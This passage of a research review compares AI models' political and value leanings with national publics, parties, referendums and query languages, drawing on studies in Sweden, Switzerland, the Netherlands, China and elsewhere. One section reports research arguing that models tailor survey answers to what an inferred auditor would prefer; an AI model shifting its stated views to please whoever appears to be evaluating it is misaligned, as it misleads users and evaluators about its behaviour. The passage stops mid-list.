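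On the other axis, DeepSeek was the most secular model, and OpenAI's GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, according to Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), which quotes the article at length, notes that Grok's answers were more religious than most other models'. The tests were in English, and a model's answers can change with the language of the question.

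A model's country of origin predicted little about its place on the map. Gemini, an American model, was close to Qwen, a Chinese one. Tunguz (2026) points out that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were also close together, while two DeepSeek models were far apart. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries and concluded that American values persist in Chinese models. A model built in one's own country may therefore not be close to the national public.

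The Economist also compared the models with American voters, using questions from an election survey and separate economic and social scales. The models were much closer to people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 than to those who voted for Donald Trump. Grok's models were more centrist than the rest on economic questions but just as liberal on social ones. The comparison uses voters from six years before the test, so part of the gap could reflect changes in American opinion since then.

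The values these surveys detect in AI models may not be specifically American. Transformer Lab, a Toronto company, gave five models the ten World Values Survey questions on which Canadians and Americans differ most. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the models were closer to Canadians overall, especially on immigration, national pride and confidence in government, but closer to Americans on religion and on whether most people can be trusted. Because the company chose questions that divide the two countries, the result shows which public the models are closer to but doesn't measure how close they are. Ali Asaria, a co-founder of the company, suggests that the models may simply resemble educated people in wealthy countries. Adding Australia and New Zealand, which the company is considering, would help to test this.

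### Survey answers and ordinary conversations

A survey requires a choice between fixed options, and many models avoid that choice in conversation. Claude refused to answer any of Transformer Lab's value questions unless the researchers told it to respond as an American or a Canadian, so its position on the survey came entirely from role-play. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* describes similar behavior in earlier models. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly for its views on 62 political questions, it declined 33 times and answered outright 24 times. It gave opinions much more often when they made it pick from a list.

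The questionnaire may also influence the answers. Language models tend to adapt to the user's views and identity, and Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard bias tests pick up this tendency. A list of political survey items suggests that a researcher is asking, and a model may give the answers a researcher would be expected to prefer. A farmer who asks the same model about fuel tax might get a different answer. Survey scores still have some value, because the lean they detect has also appeared in the longer answers that human judges read. But a distance of 0.5 or 4.2 on the map is not necessarily the distance that users experience.

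### What a national average leaves out

The Economist found that the models were often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed. In a divided country, however, a model can be far from the average and still agree with most people. Suppose people rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10, and 60% answer 1 while 40% answer 10. The national average is 4.6. A model that answers 1 is far more secular than that average, yet it agrees with most of the population and with the median voter.

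A model can be close to the average or median view in a divided country and still match few of its people. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes monitoring models continuously against World Values Survey samples from different countries. Regulators could use such a system to see which national publics a model is moving towards, but comparing averages alone would not show how many people in those countries share the model's views.

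OpinionQA, an older American test, put nearly 1,500 questions from Pew's survey panel to nine language models, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* explains. For each question, it compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distributions among the American public and within each of 60 demographic groups. The same approach could show whether GPT-4's answers were equally far from those of all Jordanians or much closer to those of young graduates in Amman than to those of the rest of the country.

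## Comparing models with parties, parliaments and referendums

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, voting advice applications asked Swedes whether owners of independent schools should be allowed to make profits, whether the whole country should be one electricity price area, and whether the tax deduction for household services should be abolished. An evaluator who started from American party platforms would not have written any of these questions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 97 statements from three such applications.

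Questions like these are the main reason to use a national spectrum as the reference point. Parties compete over what people in their country disagree about, and they put their positions on record, so an evaluator can look up the disputes and where each party stands.

Parties are an imperfect guide to the public, though. In 2016 roughly three-quarters of British MPs wanted to stay in the European Union, but 52% of voters chose to leave. On that question, a model at the centre of the House of Commons would have been far from the centre of the electorate. Referendums avoid this problem, because the median voter is on the winning side of any yes/no vote. But few countries hold enough referendums to test a model on.

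### Placing a model among parties

The simplest method is an agreement rate, the percentage of votes on which the model and a party choose the same side. It needs a baseline because a model that always answers "for" will agree 80% of the time with a party that supports 80 of 100 motions.

Another method uses expert scores. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place European parties on an economic left-right scale and on a cultural scale that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The experts have not scored chatbots, so *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's position on both scales from its votes. It uses regression to find the weighted sums of votes across all motions that best match the experts' scores for the parties, then applies the same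 weights to the model's votes.

To check the method, the researchers left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from the rest. Votes alone recovered 81% to 97% of the variation in the experts' scores. This is a good result, but it is based on at most 15 parties per country. A middle position can also result from opposite leanings that cancel out.

### Motions in three parliaments

Chen and colleagues collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They tested eight general-purpose models in each country, plus a Norwegian model in Norway and a Spanish one in Spain. They showed the models only the part of each motion that asks for action, because the preamble often contains arguments for it. The models had to answer "for" or "against", or, in Spain, "abstain".

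All the models were in the centre-left or the centre on the economic scale, and none was close to the conservative or far-right parties. In Norway they were close to Labour and the parties to its left. In Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties. Agreement rates followed a similar order in all three countries and were highest for left-wing and green parties and lowest for parties such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox.

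Chen and colleagues describe the models' cultural values as liberal-progressive, but their Dutch results don't fit that description. The models scored about 5 or 6 on the cultural scale, where low numbers are libertarian. This put them near the Christian Democrats, while the Dutch progressive parties score about 1 or 2. Yet the same models agreed most often with left-wing parties. A tendency to vote "for" motions could produce this gap if the left-wing parties also supported most of them.

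Most of the models are small, and all are old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of a centre-left pattern in that generation, but it provides little evidence about the models people use now.

### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

Switzerland allows a direct comparison between what models say about policies in general and how they vote on particular laws. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire, a voting advice application, and compared their answers to 67 questions with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house. Answers ran from yes (100) through "rather yes" (75) and "rather no" (25) to no (0). Agreement with a party was:

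agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared gap / 100²)

The models agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, although many individual models were closest to the more centrist Green Liberals.

Barmettler then asked nine leading models about 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, each model read the short German summary from the official voters' booklet and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, so the comparison with the parties' official recommendations covers the other eight models.

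On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it would agree with on the referendums.

Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points between the two tests and agreement with the centre-right FDP by only 6, but these figures exaggerate the change. Under the questionnaire's formula, a model's answer of "rather yes" still scores 75 against a politician's "rather no", while a yes against a no on a referendum scores zero. Barmettler argues that a change of scale can lower agreement but cannot reverse the order of the parties, but concedes that the study cannot fully separate scale effects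 from real changes in behaviour.

The models also differed in how often they matched the public's decision, from 97.9% for GPT-5.4 to 60.4% for Grok 4.20. Grok's score provides almost no information about its politics, because the model voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals. Its votes and score imply that a model that always voted no would have matched between 26 and 32 of the results, or 54% to 67%. Mistral's model voted no on 40. Both models rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so Barmettler attributes the pattern to an aversion to change. The other six models voted yes about as often as no.

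GPT-5.4 may have matched 47 of the 48 results because its training text included news reports of them. Barmettler compared votes held before and after the models' release and found no significant drop in agreement. But the study gives figures for only two models, from Cohere and Meta, and each had only eight later votes. Agreement for Meta's model fell from 75% to 62.5%, a difference of one vote in eight. The check is too weak to rule out memory as the explanation for GPT-5.4's score.

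### Writing tasks before Sweden's 2026 election

Bruinsma and colleagues avoided votes and questionnaires because people more often ask a chatbot to write something. They combined 107 issues (97 from the voting applications and ten of their own) with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. They worded each combination in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way and sent every version to six models, for a total of 148,302 requests in Swedish. The comparison with parties uses only the texts from neutral requests on the 97 issues from the voting applications, about 45,000 in all.

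Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against). For example, Grok 4.3 wrote 77 texts on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, and their average rating was −0.46, excluding three refusals. That average is 1.54 points from the Social Democrats' position (−2) and 2.46 points from the Left Party's (+2).

Averaged over all 97 issues, the distances for three of the models were:

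| Party, from left to right | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT Chat Latest | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Greens | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

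All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but GPT was almost exactly as close to the Centre Party, and Grok to the Moderates. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. In Chalmers University of Technology's press statement, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

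The study's distance measure may explain part of this. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would always score 0, so its distance from a party would depend only on how strongly the party answered. It would be 1 point from a party that always chose "agree" or "disagree" and 2 points from one that always chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree". GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. It could be close to the middle parties because its text expressed similar views or because those parties gave milder answers.

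The other models tended to write in favour of proposals. On neutral requests, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The paper's example of a neutral request is to write an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a case in favour. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although progressives favour the first proposal and conservatives the second. A model that supports both left-wing and right-wing proposals will look centrist when the researchers average its distances.

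Grok took the conservative side on both of those issues, so its difference from the other models is harder to explain away. It also supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22, against an average of −0.03 for the others). All of these scores depend on Gemini's ratings, which two human coders had not finished checking when Bruinsma and colleagues published the paper.

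### Why the results differ

The studies vary in country, in the age of the models, in how concrete the questions are and in whether the model has to pick a side. Sorting the results by the last two gives this table:

| | Model picks a fixed answer | Model writes a text |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire statement | Switzerland: left | Sweden: near the middle |
| Real motion or law | Switzerland: centre; Netherlands, Norway and Spain: centre-left | Not tested |

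Barmettler prefers the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become more cautious when a proposal spells out its trade-offs. If so, models should shift to the right on concrete proposals in any country. But they sided mostly with the left on the parliamentary motions, which were also real proposals. Barmettler could reply that a motion often asks the government to act without saying what it would cost. The Swedish results also show that questionnaire statements don't always produce a left lean.

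Neither the country nor the models' age can explain the shift within Switzerland, because the same eight models took both tests in German. The cause must lie in the tests, but they differ in their topics, their answer scales and whether they compare models with individual politicians or with party recommendations. Similarly, Chen and colleagues gave the same eight models motions from three parliaments, so the models' different positions in Norway and the Netherlands must come from the motions, the languages or the parties.

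The effect of the models' age is harder to isolate, because the motions study used much older models than the Swedish one and the two studies had no models in common. Barmettler compared twelve pairs of older and newer models on the questionnaire and found that six had moved in each direction. This even split is only weak evidence against a general move to the centre, since a test with twelve pairs would detect even a fairly strong trend only about 39% of the time.

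None of the studies asked one model both to vote on and to write about the same proposals. OpenAI's model could stay balanced in Swedish essays, but the Swiss test allowed only yes or no. If current models voted on the 97 Swedish statements, comparing their votes with the texts they wrote would show how much the format matters within one country.

Bruinsma and colleagues also draw a contrast with the United States, where a similar test found all models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that the political context matters, because Sweden is generally further to the left. The number of parties could also contribute, since a two-party test has no middle party for a model to be closest to.

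### What a party's name changes

To test whether models treat parties unequally, Chen and colleagues gave them the same motions again with a party named as the source, then subtracted the original level of support from the new one. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions with no name attached and 50 when they are attributed to Vox, its score for Vox is −10. Right-wing parties in all three countries had the clearest negative scores, especially with GPT-4o mini. Since the text of the motions stayed the same, only the party's name can have caused the change. The change need not be irrational, because a party's record may suggest how it would use a new power, but support fell mainly for motions attributed to right-wing parties.

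Models can also make parties sound more alike than they are. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash reported parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections after reading the parties' own explanations. Three other models judged the answers. The German results were good overall, with 98% for impartiality, but the lowest impartiality scores were for preserving the force of a party's language, which GPT-5.4 softened most.

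The softening affected the far-right AfD more than any other German party and the centre-left Social Democrats least. The AfD's name must have contributed, because its score improved the most when Peters and colleagues replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A". Harsh language may also have contributed, since it leaves more to soften. The researchers suggest that models pull every party towards a neutral tone that is already close to the Social Democrats'. In this respect the models' centre is a tone, and parties far from it lose more of what makes them distinctive.

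This evidence is tentative. No humans checked the judges, who agreed with one another less about softening than about any other aspect of impartiality. Another model had rewritten the parties' statements beforehand and roughly doubled the density of intensifiers such as "extremely", so GPT-5.4 may sometimes have removed emphasis that the party never used. In the Dutch test, the effect appeared only when the models answered in English, and it was half as strong.

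Evidence from outside the West is thinner. In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave six older models pairs of sentences that differed only in the American or Indian party or leader they named, and asked which was more plausible. Across the American tests, the models linked the Democrats with positive statements 600 times and with negative ones 43 times. For the Republicans, the counts were 48 positive and 580 negative.

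India showed no such division. The governing BJP received both the most positive and the most negative links. Kumar and colleagues, of the company Enkrypt AI, suggest that the models treat it as the most prominent and the most controversial party. If so, counting only one kind of link would have made the models look either hostile to the BJP or biased in its favour.

### Counting parties equally or by size

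A national spectrum has a range, but measuring lean requires a single point within it, and that point depends on how much each party counts. On a third legal gender, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party have a position of +2, the Liberals −1 and the other four −2. The average can treat the eight parties equally or weight them by the seats they won in 2022. In this table, a positive lean means more support for the proposal than at the reference point:

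| Reference point | Its position | Grok's lean | Average lean of the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties counted equally | −0.38 | −0.08 | +1.20 |
| Parties weighted by seats | −1.20 | +0.74 | +2.02 |

The same answers from Grok are almost perfectly neutral if every party counts equally, but clearly on the progressive side if parties are weighted by seats. Barmettler's study uses both approaches. Its parliamentary centre is an average of individual members, so the Swiss People's Party, with 58 members, counts almost six times as much as the Green Liberals, with ten. Its agreement rates are calculated for each party separately.

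Weighting parties by seats is reasonable for measuring how far a model is from the people who make the laws, but it represents the public poorly where the electoral system distorts the result. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 63% of the seats with 34% of the vote, while Reform UK won less than 1% of the seats with 14% of the vote. Weighting by votes is better for locating the centre of public opinion. Weighting parties equally is reasonable for checking that a model describes every party accurately, because supporters of a small party have the same claim to a correct answer as anyone else.

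Even counting every party equally requires a rule for which parties to include. Peters and colleagues require a party to have more than five seats or more than 3% of the vote. Reform UK would have qualified in 2024 on its vote share alone.

### Parties that others refuse to work with

In several European countries, mainstream parties refuse to govern with a far-right party. The AfD came second in Germany's 2025 election with about 21% of the vote, and no other party in parliament would form a coalition with it. Leaving such a party out of the reference point would move the centre to the left.

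A model's apparent leaning can depend on which politicians researchers choose to represent each side. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (Ricciuti, 2025) asked four models to choose between one left-wing and one right-wing politician in each of ten countries. Jimmie Åkesson of the Sweden Democrats represented the Swedish right, although the prime minister came from the Moderates. Marine Le Pen represented the right in France, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. A model that prefers a Social Democrat to Åkesson may be rejecting the far right rather than the right as a whole.

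Ricciuti used a mainstream conservative, Friedrich Merz, in Germany, which partly tests whether the models were only rejecting the far right. They still chose the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz in 86 to 98 of 100 votes. In Italy, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose Giorgia Meloni 70 times. The left lean of these older models therefore went beyond rejecting the far right, at least in Germany, but its size depended on the country and the candidates.

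Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, also found that models wrote more positively about the left than the right, and that the gap was larger for parties than for leaders. On a scale from −1 to +1, sentiment towards parties in 15 European countries averaged +0.71 for the left and +0.15 for the right. For politicians who had led their countries, the scores were +0.48 and +0.36. One possible reason is that the largest right-wing parties include some that have never led a government.

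Some would exclude parties that others refuse to govern with, arguing that a party hostile to minorities or to the constitution should not help define what counts as neutral. But a coalition boycott is a decision by rival politicians, and it can end quickly. Sweden's other parties isolated the Sweden Democrats for years after they entered parliament in 2010, yet the government formed in 2022 depended on their support. An evaluator who excluded the party during the boycott would have moved Sweden's centre to the right when it ended, even if no voter had changed their mind.

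Including every party with substantial support makes more sense when measuring where a country's opinion lies. Including a party does not oblige a model to treat its factual claims as true or to hide that other parties refuse to work with it. The model should describe the AfD's tax policy accurately to a voter who asks about it, and should mention the other parties' boycott if the voter asks about likely coalitions.

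### Where elections are not free

Party records are a much worse guide where the state decides who may compete. In Russia's 2021 election, United Russia officially won 324 of the 450 seats in the lower house, after the authorities had barred many of their critics from standing. No party with seats there has opposed the invasion of Ukraine. A model that criticised the invasion would fall outside the range of views in parliament, but that range reflects only what the state permits parties to say. Giving each party equal weight would not help, because every one of them needs the state's tolerance. The same is true in China, where the eight minor parties accept the leadership of the Communist Party.

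Surveys are the obvious substitute for free elections, but people may hide their views from an interviewer if they fear punishment. Parties in exile can speak freely, but nobody knows how many people at home would vote for them. Results from an earlier, freer election describe an electorate that has since changed. An evaluator could report how far a model is from each of these, but averaging them would not measure the national centre.

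Many countries fall between these cases and Sweden. Turkish elections are competitive enough for opposition parties to win the largest cities, but in 2025 the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition's leading presidential contender. Turkish parties' positions still show much of what people dispute, but their vote shares are less reliable as weights. A test in Turkey could therefore check whether a model explains each party accurately, without specifying exactly where the centre lies.

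## How the language of the question changes a model's lean

Bruinsma and colleagues wrote their requests in Swedish, and Barmettler gave models both Swiss tests in German. A model's score in either country could therefore depend on how it handles national disputes or on how it behaves in that language. To separate the two, researchers keep the model, its settings and the content of the question the same, vary only the query language (the language the user writes in), and compare the answers.

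Measuring a shift between languages does not require a reference point. If a model scores 4.5 in English and 5.5 in Turkish on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), it shifts by one point wherever the centre lies, because the centre cancels out:

(5.5 − centre) − (4.5 − centre) = 1

A comparison of a model's answers in two languages includes the effect of any differences in translation. If the Turkish version of a statement is milder than the English one, a model may agree with it more readily for that reason alone. Judging whether a shift between languages is a fault also still requires a reference point.

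### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested how four models write about the United States and China. They collected 13,374 news articles, in which American outlets covered China and Chinese outlets covered the United States, and chose 30 issues from each set. The issues include American gun violence, the US plan to annex Greenland, the treatment of Uyghurs and Xi Jinping's approach to governance.

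They combined each of the 60 issues with 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each model. The American models were GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, and the Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into five stances, from wholly favourable to wholly critical, with a sixth label for refusals. Gemini's F1 score, averaged across the six labels, was 0.81 on 500 texts that human annotators had also labelled.

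On China issues, the share of wholly favourable texts from DeepSeek-V3 rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. Llama's rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. The next table uses all the labels except neutral texts and refusals. It subtracts the percentage of critical texts from the percentage of favourable ones, so a positive number means that favourable texts were more common:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
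|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models, including the two Chinese ones, wrote more critical texts than favourable ones about China issues in English. In Chinese, three of the four wrote more favourable texts than critical ones. Neutral texts were still the largest group in every case, at 43% to 58%.

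Lim and Röttger conclude that Chinese-language prompts favour China and disfavour the United States. The claim about the United States fits only the Chinese models, since the American ones became more favourable on US issues when they wrote in Chinese. How the researchers grouped the issues may explain part of this. The "US issues" came from Chinese coverage of the United States and include closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and a summit of China, Japan and South Korea. A text that welcomes either of these is hardly pro-American, yet both are among the issues on which GPT-4o-mini and Llama shifted most.

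*Red AI?* (Zhou and Zhang, 2023), an older study, found a similar imbalance. GPT-3.5 was equally critical on US issues in English and Chinese, but much more critical on China issues in English. The paper suggests that censorship in Chinese text and hostility to China in English text both widened the gap.

### The query language and the model's origin

Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the influence of language and a model's country of origin. It measures how much two sets of percentages differ, in this case the shares of texts with each label. The calculation averages the two sets, measures each set's distance from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. Identical sets score 0 and, in the measure's usual form, sets with no label in common score 1.

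The mean divergence was 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. A model that wrote 35% favourable and 65% critical texts in one language, and the reverse in the other, would score about 0.066. With a split of 36% and 64%, it would score about 0.057. The language effect is therefore larger, and the difference is significant but small. The measure does not show direction, because a move towards Beijing's view and an equal move away from it score the same.

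The averages don't show how the results differed by topic. Language mattered more than the model's origin on many China issues, such as Xi's governance and China's handling of COVID-19, while origin mattered more on several US issues, including American economic policy and influence in Latin America.

The evidence about language is stronger than the evidence about origin, because the same model answered in both languages. The American and Chinese models differ in their training text, their fine-tuning and much else, and Lim and Röttger tested only two of each. They call their findings on origin descriptive.

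Even the language result depends on the translations. In English, "Chinese foreign influence campaigns" suggests covert manipulation. The Chinese version sounds less like an accusation because it uses *yundong*, which can also mean a movement or a drive. This issue was one of the five China issues that shifted most for three of the four models, and a different translation might have produced a smaller shift.

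Asking about named people avoids some of this difficulty, because a name carries no judgement that a translator could soften. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. According to the summary in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), models writing in Chinese were more favourable to figures who support Chinese values, and Western models were closer to Western values than Chinese models were.

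The finding on origin may be compatible with The Economist's values survey, even though a model's country of origin predicted little in that survey. The survey asked about religion, trust and family life, whereas descriptions of political leaders often involve disagreements between governments, and developers or their governments have more reason to care about those answers.

### Left and right in up to 32 languages

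Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the query language moves a model to the left or right on domestic questions. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, they gave the Political Compass Test to seven open models in 14 languages, using 11 wordings of the instruction for each statement. Every model showed significant differences between languages on both the economic and social axes. Of the 91 language pairs, 53 differed significantly on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis for the larger Aya Expanse model, compared with 16 and 13 for the smallest Qwen model.

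English answers were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian. In most languages, larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers than smaller ones, but this was often not the case in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian. The smaller Aya model's Turkish answers fell in the authoritarian-right quadrant.

The 11 instructions help check whether the results depend on how a researcher phrases the request ("What is your opinion on…" or "Give your verdict on…"). But the 62 statements had only one official translation in each language, so the effect of their wording was not checked. If the Turkish version of a statement appeals more to conservatives than the other versions do, that difference affects all 11 Turkish runs and looks like a stable feature of the language.

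Missing answers can also skew comparisons between languages. The smaller Llama model failed to give a usable answer almost 60 times as often in Russian as in English. If an unanswered statement adds nothing to the score, a model that often fails in one language will seem more moderate there.

*Bias Beyond Borders* reports wide confidence intervals for a DeepSeek model in 32 languages. The mean is −1.10 in English (95% interval −2.07 to −0.04) and −0.03 in Spanish (−0.97 to 0.86). The interval includes zero for 18 of the 32 languages. But the extremes clearly differ, since the interval for Portuguese lies entirely below −1.5 and the one for Zulu entirely above 1.8.

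But those extremes may reflect a tendency to agree with statements rather than a political lean. The score appears to count agreement as positive and disagreement as negative. Unless the researchers reversed the sign for left-wing statements, a high mean shows only that the model agreed with most statements. Four of the five highest means are for South African languages (Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga and Northern Sotho). Models have relatively little text to learn from in these languages, so they may agree with statements simply because they process them poorly.

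In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's best-known voting advice application, in the original German and in an English translation by native German speakers. They used each model's agreement with five parties to build an imaginary parliament, then averaged the parties' places in the seating order. On average, the models were 13.5% left of the middle in German and 15.0% in English. The Greens occupy the middle of this scale. Few Germans would call that the political centre, but the choice affects both languages equally.

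Individual models moved by 3.5 percentage points on average, some to the left and some to the right. Simplescaling S1 answered "neutral" to 21 of the 38 statements in German and to none in English. Exler and colleagues read the more frequent neutral answers in German as part of a real political difference, but the neutral answers could also produce that difference mechanically. A neutral answer is equally far from a party that says yes and a party that says no, so a model that gives many of them will score similar agreement with every party and end up nearer the middle.

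Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, controlled for wording more strictly. They asked 15 models about 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, with several phrasings of each prompt. They discarded the nine models whose answers changed too easily with the phrasing. For the remaining six, the overall left-right position of the answers in each of the other languages did not differ significantly from that in English. The exceptions were on single issues. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian supported environmental protection more strongly than answers in English did.

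Similar answers in five languages could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all of them, or that separate sets happen to agree. Weeber and colleagues tested this by retraining two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos. For each statement, they marked one answer as preferred and the other as rejected, which pushed one version of each model to the left and another to the right. The training was only in English, but the answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. A developer who adjusts a model for American politics in English may therefore also change the answers Italians get in Italian.

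### Where these studies disagree

Gurgurov and colleagues report large differences between languages, while Weeber and colleagues report almost none, but much of this conflict comes from which languages each team tested. For the big Western European languages, the evidence points to small differences in overall lean. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, the intervals for English, German, French, Spanish and Italian all overlap, and Exler and colleagues found an average difference of only 1.5 points between German and English. The larger shifts are in languages that Weeber and colleagues did not include, such as Turkish and Persian.

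For other languages, none of these studies shows that the differences remain after properly controlling for translation. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, point out that machine translation can reverse the stance of a survey statement. In their own experiments, language models translated speeches by the large parties in the European Parliament better than speeches by outsider parties. A researcher who uses a model to translate a questionnaire could therefore distort some parties' positions more than others'.

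Human translations can also change what a question asks. *LLMs and Cultural Values* compares official versions of a World Values Survey item that asks in English about "having casual sex". The German version describes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one describes sex outside a formal or marital relationship. A model could object to the Arabic version and accept the English one without being more conservative in Arabic. The official Arabic wording is still the right choice for comparing a model with Egyptians, because Egyptian respondents answered that wording, but it is a poor choice for comparing the model's Arabic answers with its English ones.

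Researchers could commission two independent translations into each language. If a model's answers to two Turkish versions differ as much as its Turkish and English answers do, the language is probably not the cause. Labat and colleagues (2026) came closer to this by varying language and phrasing together. According to Lerner and Yvon, the study found that whether an answer changes across languages depends on the question.

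### Bias or adaptation

A shift to the right in Turkish could be a fault caused by slanted or sparse Turkish training text, or it could serve Turkish speakers by bringing the model closer to their views. Deciding which requires a reference point for each language, and the answer then depends on where those points are set.

Suppose the English-speaking public has its median at 5 and the Turkish-speaking public at 7. The model from the start of this section, at 4.5 in English and 5.5 in Turkish, leans half a point left in English and one and a half points left in Turkish. It has adapted in the right direction, since giving its English answer in Turkish would have put it two and a half points left of the Turkish median. But its lean is still three times as large in Turkish as in English. If it had moved to 3.5 in Turkish instead, the shift would have been the same size but away from the Turkish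 median, so it would not have counted as adaptation.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) made this kind of comparison with GPT-4o-mini in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They took questions from the World Values Survey and the similar European Values Study on whether acts such as abortion, tax evasion and suicide can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For each country, they used the languages and wording that its respondents had seen.

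The model's answers varied considerably by language but did not reproduce the differences between countries. The model agreed most with the public in English-speaking and Western European countries. Elsewhere, its answers were often much closer to Western answers than the public's were. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, its answers for nearly all countries clustered in the range typical of rich Western democracies. In every language, it condemned nearly all forms of cheating and bribery, more strictly than people do.

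The paper interprets a negative gap inconsistently, as meaning that the model is stricter than the public on abortion but more permissive on the death penalty. The finding that the model compresses differences between countries does not depend on the sign of the gap. Weeber and colleagues found a compatible result for Western Europe, where the few differences between languages did not match the differences in public opinion in Pew's surveys.

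Most language shifts measured so far are therefore poor candidates for adaptation. The China results could be an exception, because Chinese speakers may well view China's government more favourably than English speakers do. But people in China cannot criticise the government freely in surveys or online, so nobody can say how closely the model's Chinese texts match their real opinions. Chinese is also a main language of Taiwan and one of Singapore's official languages. A bilingual Singaporean who asks GPT-4o-mini about Xi Jinping will usually get a neutral text in English and most often a supportive one in Chinese. Her country and opinions are the same in both cases, so the model cannot be adapting to her.

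There is still a case for some adaptation. A student writing in Swedish about school reform probably wants to read about Swedish parties and disputes, and an answer about American charter schools would be useless. Changing the facts is much harder to justify. A model that reports in English that the Chinese authorities detained Uyghurs in camps should also report it in Chinese. OpenAI's localisation policy similarly distinguishes tone from the balance of facts. GPT-4o-mini, which is older than the policy, swung by 36 points on China issues in the table above. Some of that swing may be tone, but leaving out every criticism in one language changes the balance of facts.

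It is harder to decide whether a model should give different verdicts in different languages on questions of value, such as whether divorce is acceptable. Supporters of adaptation can argue that a single worldwide answer imposes one culture's opinion on everyone else. Opponents reply that a model matched to each language community would always give conservatives in liberal countries, and liberals in conservative ones, their neighbours' opinions. Withholding a verdict avoids much of this dispute, but the model still has to choose which views to present.

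### Naming the country instead

If a developer does want answers that fit a country, changing the language is a weak way to get them. *LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 items from two international values surveys to ten models in 11 languages. The prompts came in four versions:

- the local language with no further instruction
- the local language, with an instruction to reply as a human
- the local language, with an instruction to reply as a person of a given nationality
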